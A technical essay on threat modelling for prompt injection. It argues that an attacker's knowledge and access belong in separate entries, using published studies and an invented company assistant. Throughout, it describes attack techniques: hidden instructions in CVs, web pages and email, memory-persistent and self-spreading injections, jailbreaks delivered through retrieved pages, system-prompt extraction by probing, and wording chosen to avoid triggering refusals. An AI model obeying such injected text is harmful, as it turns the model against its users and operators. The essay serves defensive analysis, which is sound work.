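# Threat modelling for prompt injection: what the attacker knows, how they reach the system, and what privileges are involved

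## Prompt injection and the parts of a threat model

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the model follows instructions in a piece of text whose author has no authority to give them. The author may be a customer typing into a chat window or a stranger whose email the software later summarises. The name dates from 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison recalls taking it from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it.

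A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, for what goal, and with what knowledge, access, privileges and budget. Prompt injection makes this harder to write because many people who can get text into the model's input have never used the system and have no account on it.

### Why a model may follow the wrong text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. An application has to put everything the model should consider into that sequence. In a typical assistant, the sequence starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The user's request comes next, followed by any material the software has fetched, such as a web page, a document or the result of a database search.

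Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write a call to the model as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that describes the task, d is the data, and || means that the software joins the two strings end to end. Their example is a bug-fixing assistant. The prompt tells the model to inspect a bug report and fix the fault, and the data is the report, which an outsider may have written. If the outsider adds a request for a malicious change to the code, the model receives one string containing both requests. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, divide the input into system policy, user instruction, retrieved content and tool output, but reach the same conclusion. The application can describe the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts in words, but the model still computes each next token from all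 of them.

Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers learned to prevent with parameterised queries. In a parameterised query, the programmer gives the database a command and a user's text separately, and the database engine never runs the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they have no separate slot for the text. David C thinks developers may therefore never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advises them to reduce its likelihood and limit the damage.

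Developers label the parts of a chat model's input with role tags, which mark where the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output begins and ends. The tags are supposed to settle how much authority each part carries. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far these labels register inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in an open model, gpt-oss-20b. It gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct and 83% when the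 tags were missing. The average was again 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, so the style of the passages had outweighed their label.

Ye and colleagues also looked at 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest band of measured confusion and 70% in the highest. This correlation alone doesn't show that the pattern in the activations drives the behaviour. In a separate test, however, they reworded their injected text to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style, and the share of successful attacks fell from 61% to 10%. Style therefore seems to affect whether an attack succeeds, at least for the kind of attack they designed.

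Models do not obey every instruction they read. When Ye and colleagues hid an unsophisticated command in a web page, gpt-oss-20b followed it in 26% of attempts, and each of the other models followed it in at most 2%. Training has made crude injections unreliable against many models, but it does not give developers a security boundary they can depend on.

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the software can do. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. It typically works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts and talks, contrasts a translation program, which an injection can cause to print the wrong words, with an assistant that can search and send its owner's email. A stranger could email a request to find the owner's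 password-reset messages and forward them, and the assistant would have the access needed to comply.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker enters the text in the system's own interface. For example, the user of the translation program types a demand for a pirate impression and gets one. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in material that the system later reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs against the requirements of a job. An applicant who never uses the tool hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

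Early discussion mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* and introduced indirect injection as a class of attack. They describe how an attacker can publish the injected text where a search will find it, email it to someone whose assistant reads their mail, or trick users into pasting it themselves. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

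Greshake and colleagues did much of their testing in a mock chat application that they built on OpenAI's models. Its tools let it search, read the web page the user had open, fetch other URLs, and use email, an address book and a small memory. They prepared all the content in advance, so the application could not reach any real system. In one test, an incoming email caused the assistant to send the injection on to the people in the address book. In another, the assistant saved part of the injection to its memory. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes, and then the injection took hold again.

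They also tested two commercial products. To test Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, they altered a web page on their own machine by adding instructions in hidden comments, and the chatbot read the page through the browser's sidebar. It followed the instructions and usually kept following them for the rest of the session. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was harder to manipulate. Injections in a software package could influence its suggestions, but were much less effective inside larger programs.

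Greshake and colleagues showed with transcripts that these attacks were possible, but did not measure how often they work. The Bing test also assumed that the victim opens the poisoned page or that a search retrieves it, which a real outsider would have to bring about. People do plant such text; Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed about 15,300 injections on some 11,700 live web pages.

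### Injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, which the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, distinguish the two by how the software assembles its input. Jailbreaking means trying to subvert the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text.

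A more practical test is to ask whose wishes the attack overrides. In a jailbreak, the user overrides the model's maker by persuading the model to produce something it was trained to refuse, such as a recipe for a drug. In a direct injection, the user overrides the application's developer, for example by making a translation app talk like a pirate. In an indirect injection, a third party overrides the developer in most cases and always the user, who is the victim and may never find out about the attack.

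An attacker can combine the two by using indirect prompt injection to deliver a jailbreak. When Greshake and colleagues typed known jailbreak prompts into Bing Chat, it ended the session, but such prompts worked when they were placed in a web page that Bing Chat read.

The field uses "prompt injection" more loosely than this. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Google, in an April 2026 post on injections in public web pages, describes direct injection as a user who "jailbreaks" a chatbot. This broad usage hides who the attacker is, though it has some logic because the techniques overlap. A company that buys "prompt injection protection" may receive a filter for customers who try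 to jailbreak its chatbot when it was worried about attacks arriving by email.

False information is a related problem, but Jacob and colleagues exclude it from their definition because a bogus input does not change the model's task. A shopping assistant that reads an invented five-star review and recommends the product has still done what its owner asked, though badly. If the review tells the assistant to buy the product at once and the assistant does so, the task has changed. The distinction is usable, though sometimes hard to draw, since a review can press very hard without giving a command. Willison (2026) applied a similar distinction to his own writing when he accepted a reader's point that an attack on a coding agent was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website.

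### What a threat model records

The applicant with the doctored CV illustrates the parts of a threat model. The goal is what the attacker wants to happen, here an interview. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model, its instructions, tools, users and defences. The applicant may know only that employers use models to process CVs. Access is the set of channels through which the attacker's text can enter the model's input. The applicant has one channel, the CV that the employer will feed to the model. Privilege is the set of rights the attacker already holds in the system. The applicant has none, or at most an account on the recruitment site. Budget covers money, time, computing power and the number of attempts. For one vacancy, it is probably an evening's work and a single try.

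Changing any entry in the threat model changes the problem. Suppose the attacker is a former engineer of the tool's vendor, who kept a copy of the system prompt and can repeatedly test CVs against a similar model before sending one. The document still arrives through the same channel, and the privileges are still nil. But a defence that stops every ordinary applicant may do little against this attacker, so the vendor's statement that the tool "resists prompt injection" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which of the two attackers it refers to.

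In work from October 2025 described in Willison's collection, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences by tuning attacks to each one, and the 500 human participants in a contest with a $20,000 prize defeated all the defences they tried. The original figures may have been accurate for an attacker who sends fixed text and never revises it, but readers could take them to apply to attackers in general.

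Threat models usually give too little attention to the attacker's budget, meaning the number of attempts the attacker can make. Willison holds that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, and simple arithmetic shows why one might agree. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Independence is a crude assumption, since an attacker who resends identical text may fail identically each time, while one who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Either way, a success rate per attempt is of little use to a defender without a figure for how many attempts the attacker can make.

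In AgentSecBench, Alpay and Alpay give a compact, explicit threat model. The attacker can write, or at least influence, the documents the agent fetches and the results its tools return, but does not control the system prompt, the defence code, the scoring code, or the model's weights and training data. The user's request is harmless. The attack succeeds if the model reveals a planted secret, emits a particular override token or selects a forbidden action.

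That passage doesn't specify what the attacker knows or how much effort they can spend. Alpay and Alpay's formal definition, a little further on, partly fills the gap. It has the attacker compose the malicious text as a function of the system instruction, the user's instruction and the application's policy, so the attacker is very well informed. The only limit on effort is that the attacker be "efficient", a technical bound on computation. Someone who read only the prose might picture an outsider who has to guess the instructions and policy, and would misjudge how demanding the definition is.

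### An invented company assistant

The running example is a fictitious assistant at a fictitious company that sells heating equipment and maintains its own ordering software. The assistant resembles the mock application of Greshake and colleagues but adds file uploads and a code repository (the shared store of the company's program code). A single language model does all the work, under one system prompt that the company's developers wrote.

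| Part of the system | What the assistant reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Messages from anyone who opens the company's website, and the order history of customers who log in | Answer questions, open a support ticket, change a delivery date |
| Uploaded files | Documents and photographs that customers or staff attach | Summarise them and add them to a customer's record |
| Staff email | Old and incoming mail of the staff who have switched the feature on | Draft, send and forward messages from the staff member's address |
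| Web pages | Search results, and pages whose address appears in a message or document | Open pages and follow links |
| Memory | Notes that it saved in earlier sessions | Add, change and delete notes |
| Code repository | Source code, bug reports and comments | Edit files and commit the changes |

The assistant accesses the mailboxes with the staff member's login and the repository with its own account, which has write permission.

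## Why knowledge and access should be recorded separately

The heating company's assistant takes in text at six points. An attacker needs a way to get text to one of those points and some idea of what text will work. Security papers often describe both this access and this knowledge with a single term such as "black-box". One term is too coarse for prompt injection, because access and knowledge affect different stages of an attack, can change independently and require different defences.

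### The argument

An injection succeeds if the attacker's text reaches the model's input and the model obeys it. If a is the probability that a given text reaches the input, and q is the probability that the model then obeys it, the text's chance of success is a × q. The attacker's knowledge mostly affects q, and their access mostly affects a.

Knowledge raises q because the attacker can tailor the text to its target. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports a small test of this on prompt-shield, the author's own open-source injection filter. One of its detectors compares each input with known attacks and counts near-synonyms towards a match, using a table of interchangeable words. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 when the attacker knew the table. Twenty attacks on one detector are too few to give a precise percentage, but a drop that large is unlikely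 to be due to chance.

An entry for knowledge should also name the parts of the system that the attacker knows. Another prompt-shield detector looks for sudden changes in writing style and ignores very short inputs. An attacker who exploited that gap cut its detection rate from 100% to zero, but the full set of detectors still caught all 20 inputs.

Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, ran a larger experiment on attackers who prepare in advance. They had language models attack one group of tools, summarise what had worked and failed, and then write a single injection for each test task, which involved unfamiliar tools. The injections went into the results that an agent's tools returned. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated agent tasks, these injections made the agent call the attacker's chosen tool 23.1 percentage points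 more often than a standard template sent through the same channel, averaged over three models. This figure may overstate the effect of preparation, because some of the gap probably comes from the injections being tailored to each task, while the template was not.

Access determines whether the attacker's text reaches the system, where it appears and how often the attacker can send it. With a included, the formula for at least one success in n independent attempts becomes 1 − (1 − aq)ⁿ. Suppose a stranger has written a web page that the assistant would obey 90% of the time, but the assistant has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it. The stranger's chance of success is about 1 in 1,100. A customer whose clumsy messages work 2% of the time can send a hundred of them through the chat window, and has an 87% chance that at least one works. If the stranger's text worked equally well in the chat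 window, a single message would have a 90% chance. These invented figures show that q is a poor measure of the danger without a and n.

Knowledge and access are distinct, but each can affect both a and q. A stranger who knows what the company's staff search for can raise a by writing a page that appears in their results. A form field that holds only forty characters can lower q by limiting how persuasive any text in it can be.

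Published threat models already vary knowledge and access separately. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that generates several answers under different system prompts and picks the one that best fits the user's task. It assumes an attacker who knows everything, including the defence and the parameters of the models it uses, but who can alter only the data that the model reads. *TopicAttack* (2025) describes an injection disguised as a conversation that drifts from the subject of a web page to the attacker's request. Its attacker has the same access but knows nothing about the model, the system prompt or the defences. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) assumes an attacker with equally little inside knowledge, who reaches the system through a live session with unlimited messages.

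Defences against knowledge and access also differ. A company worried about what attackers know can keep some things secret, or choose defences that still work when the attacker has read the code. If it is worried about access, it can restrict who writes to a channel, what the assistant reads from it and how many attempts one person gets. One component of Prompt-shield limits repeated attempts by keeping a running score of suspicious inputs from each source. In Munirathinam's test, ten inputs that were each too mild to trigger the filter made it stricter with their source, and it then blocked a later input on weaker evidence. This would not help against the attacker Hou and colleagues describe, who prepares elsewhere and sends one text to each target.

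If a single label covers both the attacker's knowledge and their access, a defender can't tell from it both how good the attacker's text is likely to be and how it will arrive. The defender has to guess at least one of these, and may choose the wrong defence as a result.

### Four attackers of the company assistant

Suppose the heating company runs its assistant on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A stranger downloads a copy and tests thousands of phrasings of an injected instruction on it. But the stranger has never seen the company's system prompt, and can reach the assistant only by publishing a web page and waiting for the assistant to open it. The company gains nothing by hiding the model's name from someone who already has a copy, but limiting which pages the assistant opens would make the attack harder.

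A customer with no inside knowledge can use the chat window. They don't have a copy of the model to practise on, but they can read each reply and try again. The useful measures here are capping the number of messages, monitoring for repeated probing and tightly limiting what the assistant may do for someone in the chat.

A former employee who remembers the system prompt has lost their work accounts, but they can still use the company's public chat window and email its staff. Recording them as "former employee, no access" would wrongly imply that nothing they write can reach the model. Listing each channel separately would expose the mistake. The employee could also tell a customer what the system prompt contains. Closing accounts doesn't prevent that, but rewriting the prompt would make some of the employee's knowledge out of date.

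A current developer knows the prompt and the defences and can write to the code repository, which the assistant reads. Neither secrecy nor barriers against outsiders would stop this developer, so the company needs a second person to review their changes. The developer may not need an injection, since they can edit the system prompt openly. Whether an injection would gain them anything depends on their privileges, which need a separate entry.

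The developer is white-box on the usual scale, and the customer is black-box. The stranger and the former employee are both gray-box, because each knows part of the system. But the stranger knows the model and the former employee knows the instructions, and the measures that would stop them are almost entirely different.

### The NIST scheme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 100-2e2025). This classification lists four capabilities that an attacker of a generative model may have.

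| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example at the heating company |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some of the examples from which a model learns | Plant text on websites before the model's maker collects its training data |
| Query access | Submit inputs to the model and receive its outputs | Use the chat window |
| Resource control | Change documents or web pages that the model will read while in use | Publish a page, or email a member of staff |
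| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Tamper with the copy that the company runs |

Direct injection requires query access, and indirect injection requires resource control. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the level of query access varies between services. Some let the user adjust how the model selects words or see the probability of each word, while others return only the finished text.

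An attacker's knowledge is graded separately from their access. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture and, for a generative model, its weights. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none. A gray-box attacker falls between the two, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the whole model but not its training data. Few real attackers are white-box, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system and its defences perform in the worst case.

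So far the scheme keeps knowledge and access apart, but the definition of black-box also refers to access. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a black-box attacker might have query access but no other information about the model's training. They call such attacks the most practical because the attacker uses interfaces available for normal use. Elsewhere they write of "black-box access" and "white-box access", as if the terms described how an attacker reaches the system.

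Combining knowledge and access in one label probably does little harm for predictive systems such as image classifiers, for which NIST first gives the definition. Someone attacking a classifier typically submits an image and reads the label, so low knowledge and query access tend to go together. With indirect injection, an attacker who knows little may or may not have query access. A stranger who emails the heating company's staff knows nothing about the assistant, never opens its chat window and may never find out what it did with the message. The customer in the chat window knows just as little but sees every reply. Both fit NIST's definition of black-box, since a black-box attacker only "might" have query access.

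Query access also combines two abilities, sending text and seeing the response. The stranger who emails the staff can only send text. For prompt injection, feedback therefore deserves its own entry, because it determines whether the attacker can improve the next attempt.

Model control can also be confused with knowledge when a model's weights are openly available. Vassilev and colleagues count open weights as a source of model control, which makes sense for someone who wants to remove the refusals from their own copy. But changing the copy held by the stranger in the example does not affect the one the company runs, so against the company, the download is a source of knowledge. That knowledge can also help against other models. Vassilev and colleagues note that attack text optimised on an open-weight model sometimes works on closed ones.

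"Adaptive" is ambiguous in a similar way. NIST's definition of white-box includes adaptive attacks, in which researchers state what the attacker knows about the defences. Vassilev and colleagues also apply the word to Crescendo, a jailbreak that starts with harmless questions and works towards a forbidden answer over several turns. An attacker can run Crescendo without any inside knowledge, by judging progress from the model's replies. Anyone who calls an attack adaptive should say whether the attacker studied the defence beforehand or reacted to replies.

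These ambiguities go away if white-, gray- and black-box describe only what the attacker knows. The customer and the stranger who emails the staff are then both black-box attackers, but the customer has a chat window and live feedback, while the stranger has one email and no feedback. These longer descriptions are clumsy, but a defender could act on them.

The idea of separating knowledge from access is older than prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues credit Suciu and co-authors with FAIL (features, algorithms, instances, leverage), a framework for classifying gray-box attacks. The first three cover what the attacker knows about the input properties the model uses, the learning method and the training examples. Leverage covers which of those input properties the attacker can change. For instance, the developer of a malicious phone app may know that a detector checks the permissions an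 app requests, but be unable to drop a permission the app needs to work.

In prompt injection, an attacker's leverage comes from being able to write text that the model reads. A customer may know that the assistant trusts text in its saved notes but have no way to write one. Older security standards make similar distinctions. Common Criteria, a standard for certifying security products, rates an attacker's knowledge of the product separately from their opportunity to attack it. CVSS, a scale for the severity of software flaws, scores the route of attack separately from the privileges required.

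### Five published threat models

The table sorts five threat models from 2025 and 2026 into separate entries. The last column lists unspecified details in each threat model that could change a test's result.

| Threat model | Knowledge | Channel | Write control | Feedback | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Everything: instructions, data, model parameters and the defence | Untrusted data, such as web pages and tool results | Can add an injected prompt to the data | Not stated | Number of attempts; how much of the original data the attacker may replace |
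| *TopicAttack* | The harmless text around the injection; not the model, prompts, defences or user's request | Outside documents that the application fetches | Can change the outside content only | Not stated | Number of attempts; whether the attacker knows which tools an agent has |
| Wang and colleagues | At first, the public interface and its refusal messages; more through probing | A live user session | Every field that a user can fill in | Immediate, with unlimited prompts | Whether the attacker can also write to retrieved documents |
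| Munirathinam | The filter's source code, thresholds and published test results; not the private data of one installation | At least one of user input, retrieved documents, email and tool results | "Controls" the channel, to an unstated extent | Not stated | Number of attempts; whether the attacker knows the model behind the filter |
| Hou and colleagues | The user's request, the agent's role and the attacker's tool; not the agent's internals | Results returned by tools | Text added to one result | None, with one run per target | How an outsider would see the user's request; how the attacker's tool reached the agent |

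All five papers describe the attacker's knowledge in some detail, but only Wang et al. and Hou et al. state what feedback and how many attempts the attacker gets. These two papers choose opposite extremes. Five papers are too few to show how often such papers omit these details.

Wang and colleagues come closest to defining a black-box attacker by the interface. Their attacker starts with what any ordinary user can observe and works through the fields that any ordinary user can fill in. They don't use the term black-box in their threat model, but the description matches NIST's definition on almost every point. Their paragraph on capabilities also lists hidden system prompts among the things the attacker cannot access. This could mean that the attacker can't read the system prompt, which is a limit on knowledge, or can't change it, which is a limit on access. A reader has to work out which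 is meant, and may well conclude that both are.

The same threat model doesn't make clear which channels the attacker can use. One of Wang and colleagues' three categories of attack exploits external or retrieved context, but the attacker in their threat model is a malicious customer who can write only in user-controlled fields. If the heating company relied on this threat model, it wouldn't know whether the results applied to a web page that the assistant had found by itself.

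Hou and colleagues use the black-box label more carefully than most, calling their setting "victim-internals-black-box and target-metadata-visible". The attacker can't see inside the agent but does know about the task. The program that writes the injection receives the user's request, the agent's public role, and the name and description of the tool that the attacker wants the agent to call. This is a lot to know for an attacker who can only plant text and wait for the agent to read it. *TopicAttack* assumes that the attacker doesn't know the user's request, which seems more realistic for a web page that anyone might ask about. Describing both attackers simply as black-box would hide this difference.

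The threat model in Hou and colleagues' paper also gives the attacker less access than Agent Security Bench, one of the benchmarks they use. The threat model lets the attacker add text to one tool result, but the benchmark's released code puts the same text in every result except the last. The code also builds the attacker's tool into every stage of the agent's work, which Hou and colleagues acknowledge inflates the success rate. They built a second benchmark, OpenClaw-IPI, partly to deal with these problems. In it, the text appears in exactly one result, the agent selects its own tools and the tools really run. Their method did better than the alternatives on both benchmarks, so the discrepancy doesn't overturn their main finding, but the OpenClaw-IPI figures are better for estimating the risk from a single poisoned document.

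In the same experiments, the prepared attacker succeeded more often without feedback than two rival methods did with it. Hou and colleagues gave the rival methods five attempts at each target and let them revise after each one. Against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Agent Security Bench, these methods succeeded on 58.5% and 65.0% of test cases, while the prepared attacker succeeded on 80.3% with one attempt. Against GPT-5.4-mini, the prepared attacker led the better of the two by only about three points, and each figure comes from a single run. Still, a defender who saw "one attempt, no feedback" and assumed a weak attacker would have been wrong about DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and could have avoided the mistake by checking the entry for the attacker's knowledge.

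Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's parameters, but this assumption is hard to match to their tests. Two of their attacks use the parameters to optimise the injected text, so they can't run on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose parameters are not public. The results for those two models therefore don't cover one of the main things a fully informed attacker would do. Liu and colleagues also don't specify how much write control the attacker has. Their threat model describes contaminating the data with an injected prompt, but one of their later tests involves an attack that destroys the original data. Someone who can only leave a comment under a product review could add a prompt but couldn't destroy the review.

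*TopicAttack* describes its attacker as knowing nothing about the defences, but the injected text includes a reminder meant to counter defences in which the developer repeats the user's request after the outside material. The attacker must at least know that developers commonly do this. In the tests on agents, some injections ask for actions with a named product, such as a brand of smart lock, which makes sense only if the attacker expects the agent to control one. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they rely on public knowledge about how people build such systems, which "no knowledge of the application" leaves out.

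In a broader review, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) rated 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5 for the clarity of their threat models. This was the highest of four ratings, and applicability to the real world was the lowest, at 2.9. A second reviewer checked 15 of the papers, but this check measured agreement on how to classify them, so the clarity rating may rest largely on one person's judgement. In any case, a threat model can be clear about the attacker's goal and knowledge and still omit how many attempts they get.

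### When access leads to knowledge

One might object that access and knowledge are too closely linked to be worth recording separately. An attacker who can question a system can learn about it, as Wang and colleagues assume when they describe an attacker who finds the system's limits through trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues cite two experiments in which this worked. In one, a small set of fixed requests recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. In the other, Carlini and colleagues used queries to work out the size of the internal representations in commercial language models, along with one layer of their weights up to certain symmetries. Vassilev and colleagues say this kind of extraction is often a step towards attacks that need white-box or gray-box knowledge. If access eventually gives an outsider knowledge close to an insider's,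 recording the access alone may be enough.

Attackers can use their access to gain knowledge, which is a reason to record both, with a date. Suppose that on 1 October the customer knows only what is on the heating company's website. By 8 October, after two hundred messages, they have most of the system prompt. An entry listing only "chat window" would be the same on both days, even though the customer had become much more dangerous. An entry listing only "black-box" would no longer be correct on 8 October.

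The entry should also record whether the attacker's knowledge came from their access or led to it. If the customer learned the prompt through the chat window, the company can slow down the next customer by limiting messages or blocking replies that contain parts of the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues say that stopping extraction can prevent later attacks that depend on it, but warn that determined attackers can get around query limits. If the knowledge came from a former job or a public download, limiting messages and blocking replies do nothing. Knowledge can also lead to access, as when a former employee remembers that the assistant reads bug reports and looks for a way to file one.

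How much an attacker learns also depends on the channel and the kind of information. A chat window shows the attacker each reply, while an email to a member of staff may produce no response the attacker can see. System prompts seem to leak far more easily than whole models. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Jagielski and co-authors showing that even building a functional equivalent of a model from its answers is computationally prohibitive in general. So the customer may well learn the company's instructions but is unlikely to obtain its model in the same way.

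A defender often has to guess what an attacker knows, and the guess will go out of date. A cautious company could avoid this problem by assuming that attackers have full knowledge on every channel, as Liu and colleagues do for the data their model reads. This policy is sensible, though the company may pay for protection against attackers it will never meet. It also doesn't settle what an attacker can access. Even an attacker who knows everything about the heating company's assistant can't write to its code repository without permission or some other way to get their text there.

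## What an attacker can know about the system

The stranger with a copy of the heating company's model and the former employee who remembers its system prompt are both gray-box attackers, but they know different things. A threat model can distinguish them by listing each piece of knowledge separately. Eight items cover most of what helps someone write an injection: which model the system uses, the model's weights, the system prompt, the names and arguments of the tools, the user's identity, the user's latest request, the defences, and the format in which the software shows retrieved text to the model.

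An attacker may know a given detail of the system, guess it, or not know it. A threat model should record guesses as a separate category because an injection that relies on a wrong guess can be less effective than one that leaves the detail out.

### How outsiders learn each item

| Item | How an outsider might learn it | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | Product announcements, job adverts, lists of suppliers in privacy notices, the assistant's own answers | Within months, since the company or its supplier may switch versions without saying so |
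| Weights | A download, if the model's maker has released them | A copy lasts indefinitely but stops matching the target when the company changes or retrains its model |
| System prompt | A current or former employee, a leaked copy, questions that lead the assistant to repeat it | At the next edit, which may take a developer five minutes |
| Tools and their arguments | Developer documentation, public source code, what the assistant offers to do | At the next release that alters a tool; for widely used products, perhaps not for years |
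| User's identity | Staff pages, email signatures, social networks | When the person changes job |
| User's current request | A guess from the material the user will be reading, or an insider who can see the session | Within minutes |
| Defences | Suppliers' marketing, open-source code, the wording of refusals, trial and error | At the next change of rules or filter |
| Format of retrieved text | Source code of public software for building agents, or an assistant that quotes its own input | At the next software update, which users may not notice |

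The last column gives rough estimates for ordinary commercial software. Some sources in the middle column are unreliable. For example, models often misreport their own name and version, so an attacker who has only asked the assistant which model it runs on can't be sure of the answer.

An attacker can learn some of this from the channel they use, without extra effort. Anyone who emails a member of the heating company's staff knows whose mailbox the assistant will be reading, and can often predict the request too. If the message contains an invoice, the recipient will probably ask the assistant to summarise it or forward it to the accounts department. The publisher of a web page, by contrast, usually doesn't know who will open it or why.

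### What the right names are worth

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an attacker gains from knowing the names of the user and the model. Its tests run in four simulated workplaces, where an agent handles email and files, Slack messages, travel bookings or a bank account. Pairing each of its 97 ordinary tasks with every attacker's goal from the same workplace gives 629 test cases. After each run, a program checks the mailbox, bank account or other data to see whether the attacker's goal was met, so no language model has to judge the result.

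The agent in the names experiment ran on GPT-4o. Every version of the attack used the same injected note except for the names. The note was disguised as a message from the user, with a request to do another job before the agent's original one. The plainest version used "the model" and "the user", and the others used a correct or incorrect name.

The channel stayed the same throughout. For each task, the benchmark looks up which tools the agent will need and places the note in their output, so the note almost always reaches the model. Any difference between versions therefore comes from q, the probability that the model follows the note.

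A year later, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison in AgentDojo's bank, again with GPT-4o (*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, 2025). Their notes told the agent to email the attacker personal data it had seen while working for the user, such as an account balance or a home address. They counted an attack as successful if any of the data leaked. They assume the attacker has "white-box access or knowledge of the retrieval system", but it is unclear whether this means the attacker can change that system or only understands it.

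| Names in the injected note | Success rate, Debenedetti and colleagues | Success rate, Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% (−22.6 points) | 11.1% (−1.6) |
| Wrong model | 23.7% (−22.1) | 11.1% (−1.6) |
| Right user | 46.1% (+0.3) | 15.8% (+3.1) |
| Right model | 44.8% (−1.0) | 14.25% (+1.6) |
| Both right | 47.7% (+1.9) | 16.79% (+4.1) |

In AgentDojo, using both right names added 12 successes out of 629 cases, a gain of 1.9 points. Debenedetti and colleagues give a 95% margin of about 3.9 points either side of the 47.7% success rate. If the runs are independent, the margin for the difference between two such rates is about 5.5 points, so the gain could easily be chance. However, the runs used the same cases, and comparing them case by case could detect a smaller effect. Twelve extra successes would be statistically significant if no more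 than about 36 cases changed outcome between the two versions, but the overall rates don't show how many did. The success rate was slightly lower with only the right model name, which also suggests that right names make little difference.

The losses from wrong names are more than eight times their standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain them. AgentDojo's system prompt tells the agent its user's name, so a note signed by someone else contradicts what the agent has already read. That may explain the loss from getting the user's name wrong, though Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test it.

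These figures give an attacker a reason to leave names out. Suppose a right name adds 1.9 points and a wrong one subtracts 22. If g is the probability that the guess is right, guessing helps on average only when 1.9g is greater than 22(1 − g), so g must be above 92%. An attacker who is 80% sure of a name does better to write "the user".

The results from the bank are much harder to interpret because Alizadeh and colleagues give no margins for this comparison and don't say how many cases it used. Their main test combined 16 tasks with four injected requests, making 64 cases. If the names experiment used the same 64, each case would account for about 1.6 points, and the gain from knowing both names would come from only two or three cases. The margin on that difference would be about 12 points either way. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4.1 points would require roughly 1,200 independent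 cases for each version of the note. Their statement that right names "can substantially increase efficacy" is therefore too strong for the evidence.

Wrong names appear to matter far less in the bank than in AgentDojo as a whole, but the sample is too small to establish this either. If a wrong name had halved the success rate, as it did in AgentDojo, we would expect four successes in 64. The reported rate corresponds to about seven, a difference that chance could explain.

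Both papers also contain unexplained gaps between results that are larger than any gain from using the correct names. In their main test, where the note named both the user and the model, Alizadeh and colleagues report a success rate of 7.8% for GPT-4o, less than half the 16.79% in the names experiment. A separate table in the AgentDojo paper gives a rate of 57.7% for what appears to be the same attack on GPT-4o, ten points above the rate with both names correct. It is therefore safer to compare rates within a table than between tables, and neither paper's rates should be assumed to hold for the agents of 2026.

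### Knowing the model's habits, the tools and the request

Knowing which model a system uses probably helps an attacker more in preparing the attack than in addressing the model by name. In early runs, Alizadeh and colleagues noticed that models responded more cautiously when an injected request contained the word "password", so they wrote versions with and without it. A request for the password alone failed every time on every model except Llama 4, while a request that left passwords out succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 93% of cases. The versions asked for different data, so they don't cleanly measure how much knowing the model helps. But an attacker who knows the target's model can test requests on it from their own account and choose one that is likely to work.

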